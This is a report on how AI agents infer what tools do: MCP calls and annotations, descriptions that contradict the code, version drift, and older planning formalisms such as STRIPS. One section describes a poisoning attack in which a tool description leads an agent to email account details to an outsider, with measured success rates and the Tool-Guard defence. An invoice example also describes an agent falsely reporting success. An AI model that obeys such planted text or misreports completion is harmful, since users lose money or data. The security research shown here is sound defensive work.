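# How AI agents model the effects of the tools they call, and how reliable chained tool use is

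## What must an agent know about the applications it calls?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, until it judges the task done. Most of its actions are calls to tools, which are any functions, services or commands the agent can call, such as a payment service, a mailbox, a database or a command line. An agent can use these tools to issue a refund, delete a folder or write to a thousand customers. To use them well, it needs some understanding of the software it calls: when a call will work, what the call will change, and what the reply leaves out.

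"Application grounding" here means how far an agent's beliefs about an application match what calls to it require and what they change. "Beliefs" means the assumptions behind the agent's calls and its reports to the user, and implies nothing about whether the agent has a mind. "Application grounding" is not an established term, and researchers mostly study the same questions under other names, including world modelling, tool contracts, effect awareness and operability.

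### One tool call, step by step

A language model "can only produce text", as Weber writes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (2026), so other software has to carry out the application calls it writes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls that software the harness and defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. In each round, the harness assembles the model's prompt, runs its tool calls, keeps track of the task and returns the results to the model.

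Many harnesses and services talk to each other through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement from July. The worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, is a weather lookup. It runs like this:

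1. The harness asks the service which tools it offers. For each tool the service returns a name (`get_weather`), a description ("Get current weather information for a location") and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of parameters. This tool has one required parameter, a text field called `location`.
2. The harness shows the listing to the model together with the user's request. The model writes a call, consisting of the tool's name and `New York` as the location.
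3. The harness sends the call to the service, which runs its own code.
4. The service sends back a short text with the temperature and conditions (72°F, partly cloudy) and a flag, `isError`, with the value false. The harness adds the text to the conversation, and the model writes its next call or its answer.

OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes a flow in which the developer sends the tool definition, the original prompt, the model's call and the call's output back to the model, which then writes a final answer. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only this text to work from.

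Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract between the developer's application and the model. The contract covers only which operations exist and "what shape their inputs and outputs take". An MCP listing gives a tool's name, description and parameters, and may also include a schema for its replies and some hints about its behaviour. It has no required field for what must be true before a call or what will be different afterwards. This hardly matters for a weather lookup, because the lookup changes nothing.

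### State, preconditions and effects

What an agent knows about the applications it calls matters a good deal once a call changes something. For example, an agent at a small company might be told to settle invoice 1042, for £240, from the customer's saved card. It plans to call its three tools in order. `charge_customer` takes the money through a payment service, `mark_invoice_paid` updates the accounting system, and `email_receipt` sends a message from the company's mailbox.

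The state of these applications is everything they currently store, including the saved card and past payments, the invoice and its status, and the messages in the mailbox. A call that only looks at the state is a read, and a call that changes it is a write. All three calls in the plan are writes. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards agency published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, classifies tool access by this distinction, from read-only through constrained writes to full write access. Participants also suggested asking whether an action's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. These distinctions matter because an unneeded charge in the example would take £240 from someone, whereas an unneeded read would only waste a second or two.

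A precondition is what must hold for a call to work or be appropriate. A call that works may still be inappropriate. The payment service will refuse an expired card, but it would normally accept a valid card even if the customer has already paid by bank transfer. An effect is what a call changes in the state or in the outside world, and a side effect is any effect beyond the one the agent made the call for. When the agent charges the card, the intended effect is to move £240. The charge may also cost the company a fee and set off an alert on the customer's phone, which are side effects.

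Input schemas capture only a small part of what an agent must know about an application. A schema can require a departure date and fix its format, but one of the sample errors in the MCP specification reads "Invalid departure date: must be in the future." Unless the tool's description mentions that rule, the caller learns it from a failed call.

An application's state also changes while the agent is doing something else. Since July 2026 MCP has had no sessions, so each request is self-contained, but applications can still keep state between calls. In the specification's example, a `create_basket` call returns the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model must include in every later call about the basket. If baskets expire, the specification recommends stating the time limit in the tool's description, where the model can see it. An agent without that information may make plans that rely on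 a basket that no longer exists.

### What the agent can and cannot see

A little notation makes the rest easier to state. Write s for the complete state before a call, and a for the action, meaning a tool's name together with its arguments. The call takes the applications to a new state s′ according to a transition function T:

s′ = T(s, a)

The agent sees neither s nor s′ in full. It receives an observation o, which depends on the new state and on the call:

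o = O(s′, a)

Most of the new state s′ does not appear in the observation o. The reply to `charge_customer` might contain a payment number and a status, while s′ also includes the fraud checks still to run, the customer's earlier payments and the entire accounting system. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) writes a run as alternating observations and actions, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ. The agent has to choose each action based on the record so far.

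The standard name for this set-up, once one adds a reward for doing well, is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, whatever the route to that state. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, place in the hidden state the user's real intent, the actual implementation of every tool and the current health of every service. What the agent observes is the conversation, the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, and the output of calls it has already made. (They write the transition as a probability distribution over next states. The simpler T(s, a) will do if s includes everything, down to the load on the server.)

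The implementation is the interesting item on their list, because it means the agent is uncertain about T as well as s. More reads can settle whether invoice 1042 is still open, but they reveal much less about what the accounting system will do when the invoice's status changes.

Test environments for agents have the same structure. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, the hidden state combines a snapshot of a database (orders, flights, balances) with the customer's identity and preferences, according to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025). Its database tools are deterministic, so the same call in the same state always has the same result, and only the simulated customer's replies vary. Most real services are less predictable. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-relationship software, also hides the raw records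 from the agent, and it checks both the course of the run and the final records.

*ProgAgent* (2026) divides the state into the environment, which includes databases, files and tools, and the agent's interaction history, which includes its instructions, the replies it has received and its reasoning. Tool calls may change the environment, and every action and reply is added to the history. Poor application grounding appears as a mismatch between the two, for instance when the history contains the sentence "the customer has paid" but the payment service has no record of the payment.

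Upreti and colleagues use "world model" to mean everything the agent maintains about its situation: how the environment works, what the tools do, its own limits and what the task requires. In a narrower sense, a world model predicts the next state or reply from the current state and an action, so it is an estimate of T and O in the notation above.

### Three ways to be wrong

An agent can be wrong about whether a call is possible, what the call changes, or what the call's reply proves. The invoice job can fail in each of these ways.

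Suppose the agent charges the card and then calls `mark_invoice_paid`, but the accounting system rejects the call because invoice 1042 is still a draft, which a manager must approve before anyone can mark it paid. The agent wrongly assumed that the invoice met the call's preconditions. It learns of the mistake because the application enforces its rule, but £240 has already left the customer's card. MCP separates malformed requests from execution errors, such as a broken business rule, and recommends that the harness pass execution errors to the model, which can often correct itself. This only helps with preconditions that the service checks. If the customer had already paid by bank transfer last week, the card charge would still go through and every reply would look normal.

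Now suppose the manager has approved the invoice. The agent charges the card, marks the invoice paid and emails the receipt, and all three calls succeed. But the agent doesn't know that someone at the company has set the accounting system to send a receipt whenever an invoice becomes paid, so the customer gets two. When the agent marked the invoice paid, it expected T(s, a) to differ from s in only one status field, but T(s, a) also included an outgoing email. No error appears, and the reply to `mark_invoice_paid` may not mention the email. Hidden workflows like this one are a problem because the tool's description can be accurate but incomplete.

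In the last version, `charge_customer` returns the status "accepted", which at this payment service means only that the charge is queued. The agent assumes the money has arrived, marks the invoice paid, sends the receipt and tells the user that everything is settled. An hour later, the bank declines the charge. The agent's report is a false success, a claim that the task is done when the state shows otherwise.

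An agent can conclude from a reply only what is true in every case where the service would send that reply. The payment service returns "accepted" both for charges that will clear and for charges that will not, so the agent can't tell from "accepted" whether a charge will clear. Similarly, `isError: false` shows only that the service reported no failure, not that the user has what they asked for. MCP also allows a reply that is neither success nor failure, in which the service asks for more input, such as the user's confirmation. The call then stays incomplete until the harness repeats it with the answer attached.

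One kind of mistake easily leads to another. An agent that misreads a reply has a false belief about s′, the state from which the next call starts. After the card was declined, the calls to the accounting system and the mailbox worked as designed, but they were inappropriate because the payment they presupposed had not happened. Distinguishing the mistakes is still useful because a remedy for one may not help with the others. Looking up the payment again the next day would catch the declined card but would not stop the second receipt. A clearer error message might get the draft invoice approved sooner, but a customer paying twice produces no error message.

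### Other meanings of "grounding"

"Grounding" has long had several meanings. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five in work on minds and machines, and says people often conflate them. Referential grounding links a representation to the thing in the world it stands for, sensorimotor grounding links it to perception and movement, relational grounding to other words, and epistemic grounding to information in a knowledge base. Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they have understood each other. According to *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021), researchers in language processing usually use the word to mean linking concepts to a context, such as a knowledge base, images or a conversation. The survey *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (2025) uses it for an agent's understanding of tool documentation.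 Application grounding requires more than that understanding, because documentation can be wrong or incomplete.

Two of the current uses are easy to confuse with it because they appear in the same products. One is grounding answers in documents, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. In the common form that Weber describes, software splits a document collection into chunks, finds those most similar to the user's question and inserts them into the prompt, so that a reader can check the answer against its sources. This kind of grounding concerns whether an answer agrees with a text. An agent could retrieve the payment service's manual, follow it exactly and still charge a customer who has already paid, because the manual contains nothing about that customer.

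The other is GUI grounding, for agents that operate software by clicking and typing in its graphical interface. *Towards GUI Agents* (2026) defines the task as predicting an action type and a box on the screen from an instruction and a screenshot. A prediction counts as correct if the action type is right and the centre of the predicted box falls inside the annotated one. Models are now good at this. The strongest open models evaluated in *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) score 93 to 96% on ScreenSpot-v2, a standard test.

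Yuan and colleagues argue for judging a click by its outcome instead of its position. They executed three models' clicks and found that about one in five of the clicks that the box rule rejects on a code-hosting site, and one in three on an online shop, had the same outcome as clicking the target. For example, a shop may link both a product's picture and its title to the same page, but the box covers only one of them. Judging clicks by outcome brings GUI grounding closer to knowledge of effects, but the test doesn't cover what happens on the server. The test software cancels every request that would change data there, so that each click starts from the same page. It can therefore show that two clicks send the same request, but not what the server would do with it. An agent could find the "Mark as paid" button every time without knowing that pressing it emails the customer.

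## Where does an agent learn what a tool does, and can it trust the source?

Before an agent first calls `mark_invoice_paid`, it knows about the tool only from the model's training data and from whoever publishes the tool. After the first call, it can also learn from the tool's replies. None of these sources shows the agent the code that will run, a limit that *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a visibility gap.

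### What each source can tell an agent

A model's training data includes a great deal of public documentation and code, so the model often knows roughly how a popular service behaves, for instance that a payment service can refund a card charge. This knowledge goes beyond what the supplier chose to write in the tool's listing. But it describes past versions of the service, and it can't include a company's private set-up, such as a rule that emails a receipt whenever an invoice is marked as paid. Many tools are also too new to appear in the training data. The official MCP registry, a public list of servers (programs that offer tools to agents), grew from 16,548 to 24,135 servers between 14 July and 22 August 2026 (Afsar, 2026, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*). A model that finished training before July can know about the servers added in that period only through any older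 services they connect to.

**Name and description.** The description is the natural place for a supplier to explain when to use a tool and what it changes, but suppliers don't have to include this. Of the 19,200 tools that Shi, Zhang and colleagues extracted from MCP servers, 2,170 (11.3%) had no description. They suspect that developers left out the comment at the top of a function, which MCP's Python software kit can turn into the tool's description. Without a description, the agent has to guess what the tool does from its name and parameters.

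**Parameter schema.** Afsar checked the schemas of 2,766 tools and found no fatal violations of the format. Even a valid schema, though, gives at most clues about a tool's effects. For example, an optional parameter called `private` suggests that the tool creates something other people might see, but the schema may not specify what happens when the caller omits the parameter.

**Documentation.** A manual can cover preconditions, fees and advice on retries, but an MCP tool listing doesn't include it, so the agent needs another way to access it. The registry can't replace the manual. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) covers all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026, and none contains tool definitions because the registry's format has no field for them. Someone who vets a server only by its registry entry therefore doesn't see the tool definitions that the model will read.

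A tool's earlier replies are the only evidence an agent gets from the running application. Errors are especially useful, since they can reveal preconditions that the tool's listing left out. The list of changes for the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol clarifies that invalid-input errors should reach the model in the same way as other failed calls. But a reply covers one call in one state, and it contains only what the developer put there. Shi, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a weather tool whose code also stores the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and sends an analytics event. If the replies contain only the weather, an agent can't learn about these other effects from them, however often it calls the tool.

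### MCP's four annotations

MCP does have a machine-readable place for some information about effects. Since March 2025 suppliers have been able to attach tool annotations, which are optional hints about a tool's behaviour. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a March post about them, explains the four yes-or-no hints and their defaults:

| Annotation | What "true" means | Default if the supplier omits it |
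|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive, as opposed to additive | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Calling it again with the same arguments is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | It interacts with an open world of external entities | true |

An idempotent operation leaves the same state whether the agent performs it once or several times. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is normally idempotent, but charging a card £240 isn't, because a second call charges it again. An open-world tool, such as a web search, may return text written by strangers, so the open-world hint is relevant to how far the agent should trust the reply as well as to the call itself.

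The destructive hint covers less than its name suggests. A card charge adds a payment record and deletes nothing, so a conscientious supplier could mark `charge_customer` as non-destructive. In this report, "destructive call" has a broader meaning and covers any write that deletes data, reaches other people, moves money or otherwise cannot be undone. Charging the card and emailing the receipt are both destructive calls, whatever their annotations.

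The defaults are cautious, so a harness that follows them assumes that a tool without annotations may write or destroy data, have further effects if called again, and reach the outside world. This is sensible for an unknown tool, but it means the harness treats an unannotated weather lookup the same as an unannotated `delete_folder`. It must then ask the user about both, or ignore the defaults and ask about neither. According to the March post, harnesses vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

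All four hints are advisory. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page of the official C# documentation, describes them as "not guaranteed to provide a faithful description of tool behavior" and says harnesses should never base tool-use decisions on annotations from untrusted servers. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, questioned how a harness could use a flag it can't trust. In response, the specification lets each harness weigh the hints according to the information it has about the server.

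This makes them useful mainly where trust already exists. A company that runs its own servers can let its harness skip confirmation for tools marked read-only and require it for tools marked destructive. From an unknown server, `readOnlyHint: true` is no help with that decision, because skipping the confirmation is safe only if the hint is true. (Whether the model itself acts on the hints is a separate matter.)

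The two latest revisions of MCP did not change the four hints. The November 2025 revision added guidance on tool names, a default dialect for schemas and experimental support for long-running tasks. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists changes in the July 2026 revision, including the removal of sessions, more expressive schemas and a required freshness period on tool lists, but none to the annotations. MCP's Ruby documentation gives the same four hints with the same defaults.

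Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote together. The group working on annotations also lists as an open question whether a tool's annotations should be able to change between calls. That would help with a tool that runs any database command it receives, because the command might read data or delete it, and a fixed hint can't distinguish the two cases.

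### How many tools carry annotations?

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted the annotations on 98,291 tools. They started from a snapshot of the official registry taken on 27 July 2026, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded about half of these, which offered no remote address, because examining them would have meant running their code. They asked the remaining 9,234 for their tool lists without logging in; 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the others failed to connect. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so their census records what suppliers declare without testing whether it is true.

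They found at least one of the four hints on 74.0% of the tools. But one publisher supplies 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) and sets all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share with at least one hint falls to 52.8%.

A hint can also be present and carry no information. The destructive hint means something only for a tool that isn't read-only, yet more than half of all the tools are marked read-only and also have a value for it. Only 12.9% have a destructive hint that applies, and 3.1% are marked as tools that may do something destructive. Leaving out the dominant publisher hardly changes these two figures (11.7% and 3.2%). So when a harness decides whether a tool could be destructive, which is where a wrong belief does the most harm, it usually has either a default or the supplier's claim that the tool only reads.

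Afsar's figures look much worse. Afsar randomly sampled 400 of the 7,258 active servers that install through npm, a distribution system for JavaScript software, and run on the user's own machine. Afsar launched each server once, with no repairs or login details, and only 195 started and completed the opening exchange. Of the 2,766 tools these servers offered, 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. Under the same procedure, the share had been 41.5% for a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers, so studies of well-known servers are likely to overstate how common annotations are.

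The corresponding census figure is 26.0% without annotations. The one large publisher accounts for most of the gap, since excluding it raises the census figure to 47.2%. The remaining 12 points probably have several causes. The census covers hosted servers and Afsar's sample covers locally installed ones, so the two populations barely overlap.

Afsar's percentage is also less precise than a sample of 2,766 tools would suggest. Every server annotated either all of its tools or none, so the sample is more like 194 yes-or-no observations (excluding one server that had no tools). A single server with 300 tools could move the overall share by almost 11 points. Of the 194 servers, 122 (63%) annotate nothing. Outside the one publisher's fleet, around half of the tools seem to come with no annotations.

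### Descriptions that do not match the code

Where annotations are missing, the agent depends on the description, which may be wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues define a mismatch precisely. Write Φ for a tool's function and Ψ for its set of effects, with "claim" marking what the listing conveys and "act" what the code does. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

Under the second condition, a tool is inconsistent if it has an effect that its description omits, but the description may list effects that never happen.

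To apply this to thousands of tools, they built a checker that gathers each tool's code, including the functions it calls, and shows it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the tool's description. The checker prompts the model twice, once to ask whether the code and description are consistent and once to ask whether they are inconsistent. On real tools that people had labelled, asking about consistency alone detected 47% of the mismatches. Asking about inconsistency detected all of them, but about one in five of the alarms was false. When the two answers differ, the checker uses a third prompt to weigh the reasons given for each.

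The checker found mismatches in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of the 19,200 tools in the dataset and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had both a usable description and usable code. Of the 2,214 servers, 35% had at least one such tool. People then checked 200 tools that the checker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found eight false alarms and five misses. Because the checker passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged, applying both error rates to all the usable tools raises the estimated share with mismatches to about 13%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five misses. The study covers only servers written in Python.

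About three quarters of the mismatches concern what the tool is for. The most common kind, at 35.4%, is a description of something the code doesn't do. For example, one tool submits orders to a currency exchange. According to its description, the user must approve each order, but the code submits orders directly. An agent that relied on this description would have a reason not to ask the user itself, so orders could go through without the user's approval.

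The other quarter are undeclared side effects. For example, one tool saves generated code to a file and also changes the file's permissions. A PDF converter has both faults, because it is described as working locally but its code uploads the document to an outside service.

Carelessness would explain many of these cases. Shi, Zhang and colleagues mention imprecise specifications, stale documentation and features that changed after someone wrote the description. Servers also have many ordinary bugs. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) identified 407 MCP-related issues among 3,282 closed bug reports. Because 8.3% of servers account for 60.3% of the mismatches, an organisation that vets its suppliers could avoid a large share of them. It would need to compare descriptions with code, because security scanners built for other purposes miss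 most of these cases. Of 197 mismatches that people had confirmed, Agent Scan flagged 50 and MCP-Shield flagged 21.

Descriptions can also be poor without being false. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) treats vague or badly written descriptions as "smells", a programmers' term for signs of poor quality. Its experiments altered descriptions and measured how tool use changed. The study found these faults throughout the MCP ecosystem and found that fixing them gives a server an advantage over its competitors. Suppliers therefore have a commercial reason to write descriptions that make models more likely to choose their tools, but those descriptions may still be incomplete.

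### Interfaces that change after an agent has read them

An accurate description can become wrong when the supplier releases a new version. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reconstructs 89 days of the MCP registry's history and finds that 11.9% of server descriptions changed within 30 days. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes, while three quarters of the servers that could be followed for long enough never changed their descriptions. These descriptions are the registry's summaries of whole servers, but the tool lists that models read may change at a different rate.

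A tool's behaviour can change even when its description does not. *ProbeID* (2026), which tests whether tools still behave as they did when they were approved for use, reports such drift in a tool with a pinned version (one fixed by the user). The version number stayed the same because the change was in the service behind the tool. Drift is also easy to misjudge. The study excluded one apparent case, in a tool that lists accessible folders, because the change was on the machine taking the measurements, not in the server.

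*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that a call can do the opposite of what the model intended if the server runs a different version of the tool from the one the model read about. An MCP call doesn't identify which version's description the model read. GitHub's server, for example, has a tool called `create_repository` with an optional `private` setting. If the caller omits the setting, version 1.4 creates a private repository and version 1.3 creates a public one. A model that has read the 1.4 description and wants a private repository can therefore correctly omit the setting. But if the call reaches a machine that still runs 1.3, or an operator goes back to 1.3 while the call is waiting for approval, the same call requests a public repository. Kim and Kang reproduced both situations with the real server software, recording the requests locally instead of creating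 repositories.

Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, every tool list must come with a period for which a stored copy counts as fresh, and a harness can subscribe to notices that the list has changed. These measures help with the next call, but not necessarily with one the model has already written. In another of Kim and Kang's experiments, a model hosted by OpenAI wrote calls that left out the recipient, relying on a safe default. While the calls were waiting for permission, the server changed the default and sent a notice, but all 12 calls ran with the new default.

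Rereading the list wouldn't help when a tool's behavior changes but its description doesn't. Kim and Kang include a change between two releases of DBHub, a database server, among the cases that comparing descriptions can't detect. In read-only mode, the older release let a call change the database, while the newer one rejected the same call in all five trials.

Writing the setting out is a cheap partial remedy. With `private: true` in the call, both GitHub versions produced a private request. Kim and Kang also propose a fuller one, which ties each call to the version that the model saw. The harness may pass the call to one later version, chosen in advance, if an analysis of the source code shows that this particular call would keep its approved effects. They compared it with other policies on six waiting calls:

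| Policy | Three calls that would stay private | Three calls that would become public |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only the original version | blocked | blocked |
| Approve the new version for all calls | completed | completed, with public results |
| Kim and Kang's check of each call | completed | blocked |

Six calls is a small test, and the method requires someone to write and review a profile of each server. Those profiles may last, though, since four of them covered 32 official releases and only three of the releases needed further review.

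### Descriptions written to mislead

A supplier can also write a description in order to change what an agent does. This can work because the model reads the descriptions alongside the user's request and has no reliable way to treat some of that text as mere information. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, write the choice of the next action as

aₜ ~ π(mₜ, {d_κ}),

where mₜ is the agent's record so far and {d_κ} is the set of all visible tool descriptions. The agent's choice thus depends on every description in the set, including those of tools it never calls. In their illustration, a user asks for a bank transfer, and the description of an unrelated backup tool leads the agent to email account details to an outsider first. The backup tool itself never runs, so inspecting its code or its calls would reveal nothing.

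They measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. They altered the descriptions of roughly 40% of the tools, choosing rarely used ones, and counted how often the agent took a step that served the attacker, such as sending money. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the attack succeeded in 10.3% of tasks. The rate rose to 15.5% when an automated method refined the wording, and to 19.6% when they altered the four most used tools and added an imitation of the target tool.

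GPT-4o was more susceptible to attack than its smaller version, perhaps because it is better at following instructions. Under attack, the GPT-4o agent still completed most of the users' tasks, so users might not notice anything wrong. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

Filtering out irrelevant tools, repeating the user's request and telling the model to ignore stray instructions all left the success rate relatively high. Shi, Wang and colleagues' own defence, Tool-Guard, relies on isolated planning, which keeps suspect influences apart while the agent chooses its next call:

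1. The harness divides the tools into two groups. At first one group holds every tool and the other is empty.
2. It asks the model for the next call separately for each group, showing only that group's descriptions. The model can answer that no tool in the group is suitable.
3. Before running the chosen call, a language model checks whether it fits the request and the steps so far, and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier replies. These checks don't include the tool descriptions.
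4. If the call fails a check, the harness doesn't run it. It moves the tool to the second group and plans again.

The tool that moves is often a legitimate one that the agent was about to misuse, such as the tool for sending money. It remains available for the user's real request, but when the model now considers it, the input no longer includes the text that was leading the agent to misuse it.

Over five repeated runs, Tool-Guard kept the average attack success rate at 0.8% for GPT-4o-mini, 1.5% for GPT-4o and 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attackers who knew how the defence worked and refined their text against it succeeded at most 2.1% of the time, on GPT-4o-mini. The checks block most attacks, while the isolation mainly lets the agent continue its work afterwards. With the checks alone, the attack success rate was the same as with the full system, but the agent completed only 27% of its tasks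 under attack, compared with 59%.

The defence used about one and a half times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) and took 3.7 times as long. Attacks also still reduced the share of tasks that some models completed. With Tool-Guard in place, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 62% of its tasks without an attack and 38% under one.

Tool-Guard checks whether a call suits the task, and its tests assume that the attacker changed the tools' text but not what their code does. It therefore offers little protection against a false description of what a tool does. For example, a currency exchange tool's description might falsely say that orders go through an approval step. If a user asks an agent to buy currency, a call to that tool fits the request and takes its arguments from the user, so it would probably pass both checks, and the order would go out without approval.

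## How can the effects of a call be stated, and do models use the statement?

A prose description can leave out an effect without anyone noticing, and MCP's four hints are too coarse to show which records a call will change. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal, have had a more exact way to state effects since 1970.

### The STRIPS rule

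Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a planning program for a robot that moves around and pushes boxes. The program represents a state s as a set of facts. For each action a, someone writes down the preconditions pre(a), a delete list del(a) of facts that stop being true, and an add list add(a) of facts that become true. In the simplest version of the rule, an action applies if all its preconditions are among the current facts:

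pre(a) ⊆ s

The new state is then the old one minus the deletions plus the additions:

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

This puts the transition function T(s, a) in a form that a program can compute. (The original is a little more general. Its preconditions are a logical formula, and a theorem prover checks whether the formula follows from the facts.)

For the £240 charge on invoice 1042, the lists might be:

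- **pre:** `valid_card(customer)`, `owes(customer, 1042)`
- **del:** `owes(customer, 1042)`
- **add:** `payment(customer, 1042)`

Suppose s contains `valid_card(customer)`, `owes(customer, 1042)` and `status(1042, open)`. The charge applies, and s′ contains `valid_card(customer)`, `payment(customer, 1042)` and `status(1042, open)`. The invoice is still open because neither list mentions its status, so the plan still needs a call to `mark_invoice_paid`.

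The preconditions can include things that the payment service doesn't enforce. Once the customer has paid, whether by bank transfer or by an earlier charge to the card, `owes(customer, 1042)` is no longer in s, so the charge doesn't apply. This only works for the bank transfer if whoever keeps track of s knows about it.

Nilsson and Fikes assumed that an action leaves every fact outside its lists unchanged. Green's earlier system needed a separate axiom for each kind of fact that an action leaves unchanged, for example that boxes stay where they are when the robot moves. The difficulty of handling these unchanged facts is called the frame problem. Listing only the changes keeps descriptions short, but a planner then assumes that any effect missing from the lists doesn't happen. For example, if the lists for `mark_invoice_paid` omit the automatic receipt, a planner will also schedule `email_receipt`.

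Preconditions have a similar weakness, because nobody can list them all. John McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right fit, and one can always think of another requirement. Likewise, a card charge requires that the bank not decline it an hour later. The simple rule cannot express that a call might have either of two outcomes.

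### From planners to web services

In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues created the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), mainly so that different planners could compete on the same problems. One PDDL file describes the available actions, and separate files give the starting state and goal of each problem. PDDL also allows conditional effects, so it could state that marking an invoice paid sends a receipt only if the company has turned that feature on.

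*OWL-S* (Martin, Burstein and colleagues, 2004) applied the same idea to web services. An OWL-S description covers a service's inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. In the paper's example of an online seller, the inputs are a card number and expiry date, and the precondition is that the card is valid. The output is a receipt, which the caller sees, and the effect is a charge to the card. Martin and colleagues hoped that software would use these descriptions to find, call and combine unfamiliar services, which is close to what people now want from AI agents.

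OWL-S and its rivals remained niche technologies. Writing logical formulas for every service took expertise and effort, the competing frameworks were largely incompatible, and most of the research targeted services described in the WSDL format, which most of the web didn't use. WSDL itself covered inputs and outputs but not preconditions and effects, as W3C (2005) pointed out in its comment on a proposal to add them. A formal description could also be false. OWL-S gives each service a short public profile and a detailed process model, and allows the two to contradict each other. Martin and colleagues imagine a service whose profile describes a travel agent but whose process model requires book titles as input.

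### Effect types, idempotence and footprints

A cheaper kind of statement classifies a call instead of listing the facts it changes. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, use this approach in EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop for training and testing small models. Every tool in EffectWorld has one of four effect types, and each type comes with a rule for the agent:

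| Effect type | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the value is already known |
| Read | Looks at the state | Find calendar events | Don't repeat it unless there has been a write in between |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event | Read the item first |
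| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email, place an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

The line between the last two types depends on a call's consequences, so sending an email counts as destructive even though it only adds a message to the mailbox.

Each tool also has an idempotence flag, which is independent of whether anyone can undo the call:

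| | A second call changes nothing more | A second call adds another effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctable** | Move an event | Create an event |
| **Not correctable** | Delete a file | Send an email |

Deleting a file is idempotent because a second call has no further effect, but the first call still removes the file. The idempotence flag therefore helps an agent decide whether it can safely retry a call, and the effect type helps it decide whether to ask before the first attempt. An agent that took "idempotent" to mean "safe" might delete the wrong folder without asking.

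The third part of a declaration is the footprint, a list of the resources a call reads and writes. In EffectWorld, `update_event` reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, and `find_events` reads `event:*`, meaning any event. Software can use footprints to tell when two calls don't interfere with each other, or when a second read is redundant because nothing has written to the resource since the first. A complete footprint for `mark_invoice_paid` would include the outgoing mail as well as invoice 1042.

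These labels contain less information than STRIPS lists. A footprint identifies the record that changes but not its new value, and the labels include no preconditions. But a type, a flag and a few patterns per tool are enough for a program to check a recorded run. Kovalenko and Redchych call a run effect-safe if the user confirmed every destructive call in advance, the agent repeated no non-idempotent write, and it read the relevant state before every write.

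### Obtaining the statements automatically

Having to write descriptions by hand held back OWL-S, and it would be a problem for agents too, since tens of thousands of tools are available. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, had language models write the contracts instead. Each contract contains the facts a tool requires, the facts it produces, a risk label and an optional cost. They gave the models increasing amounts of evidence about each of 100 invented tools and compared the results with the correct contracts. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of listed facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that are listed. A perfect score is 1.

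| Evidence given | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Whole contract exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| The above plus schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| The above plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |

Given schemas and documentation, models described tools' preconditions almost perfectly, but they described the effects slightly less accurately than without them. Babu and Iyer found that several models said a calendar search produces a list of events, as the documentation suggests, but the next tool in the workflow needed the identifier of one particular event.

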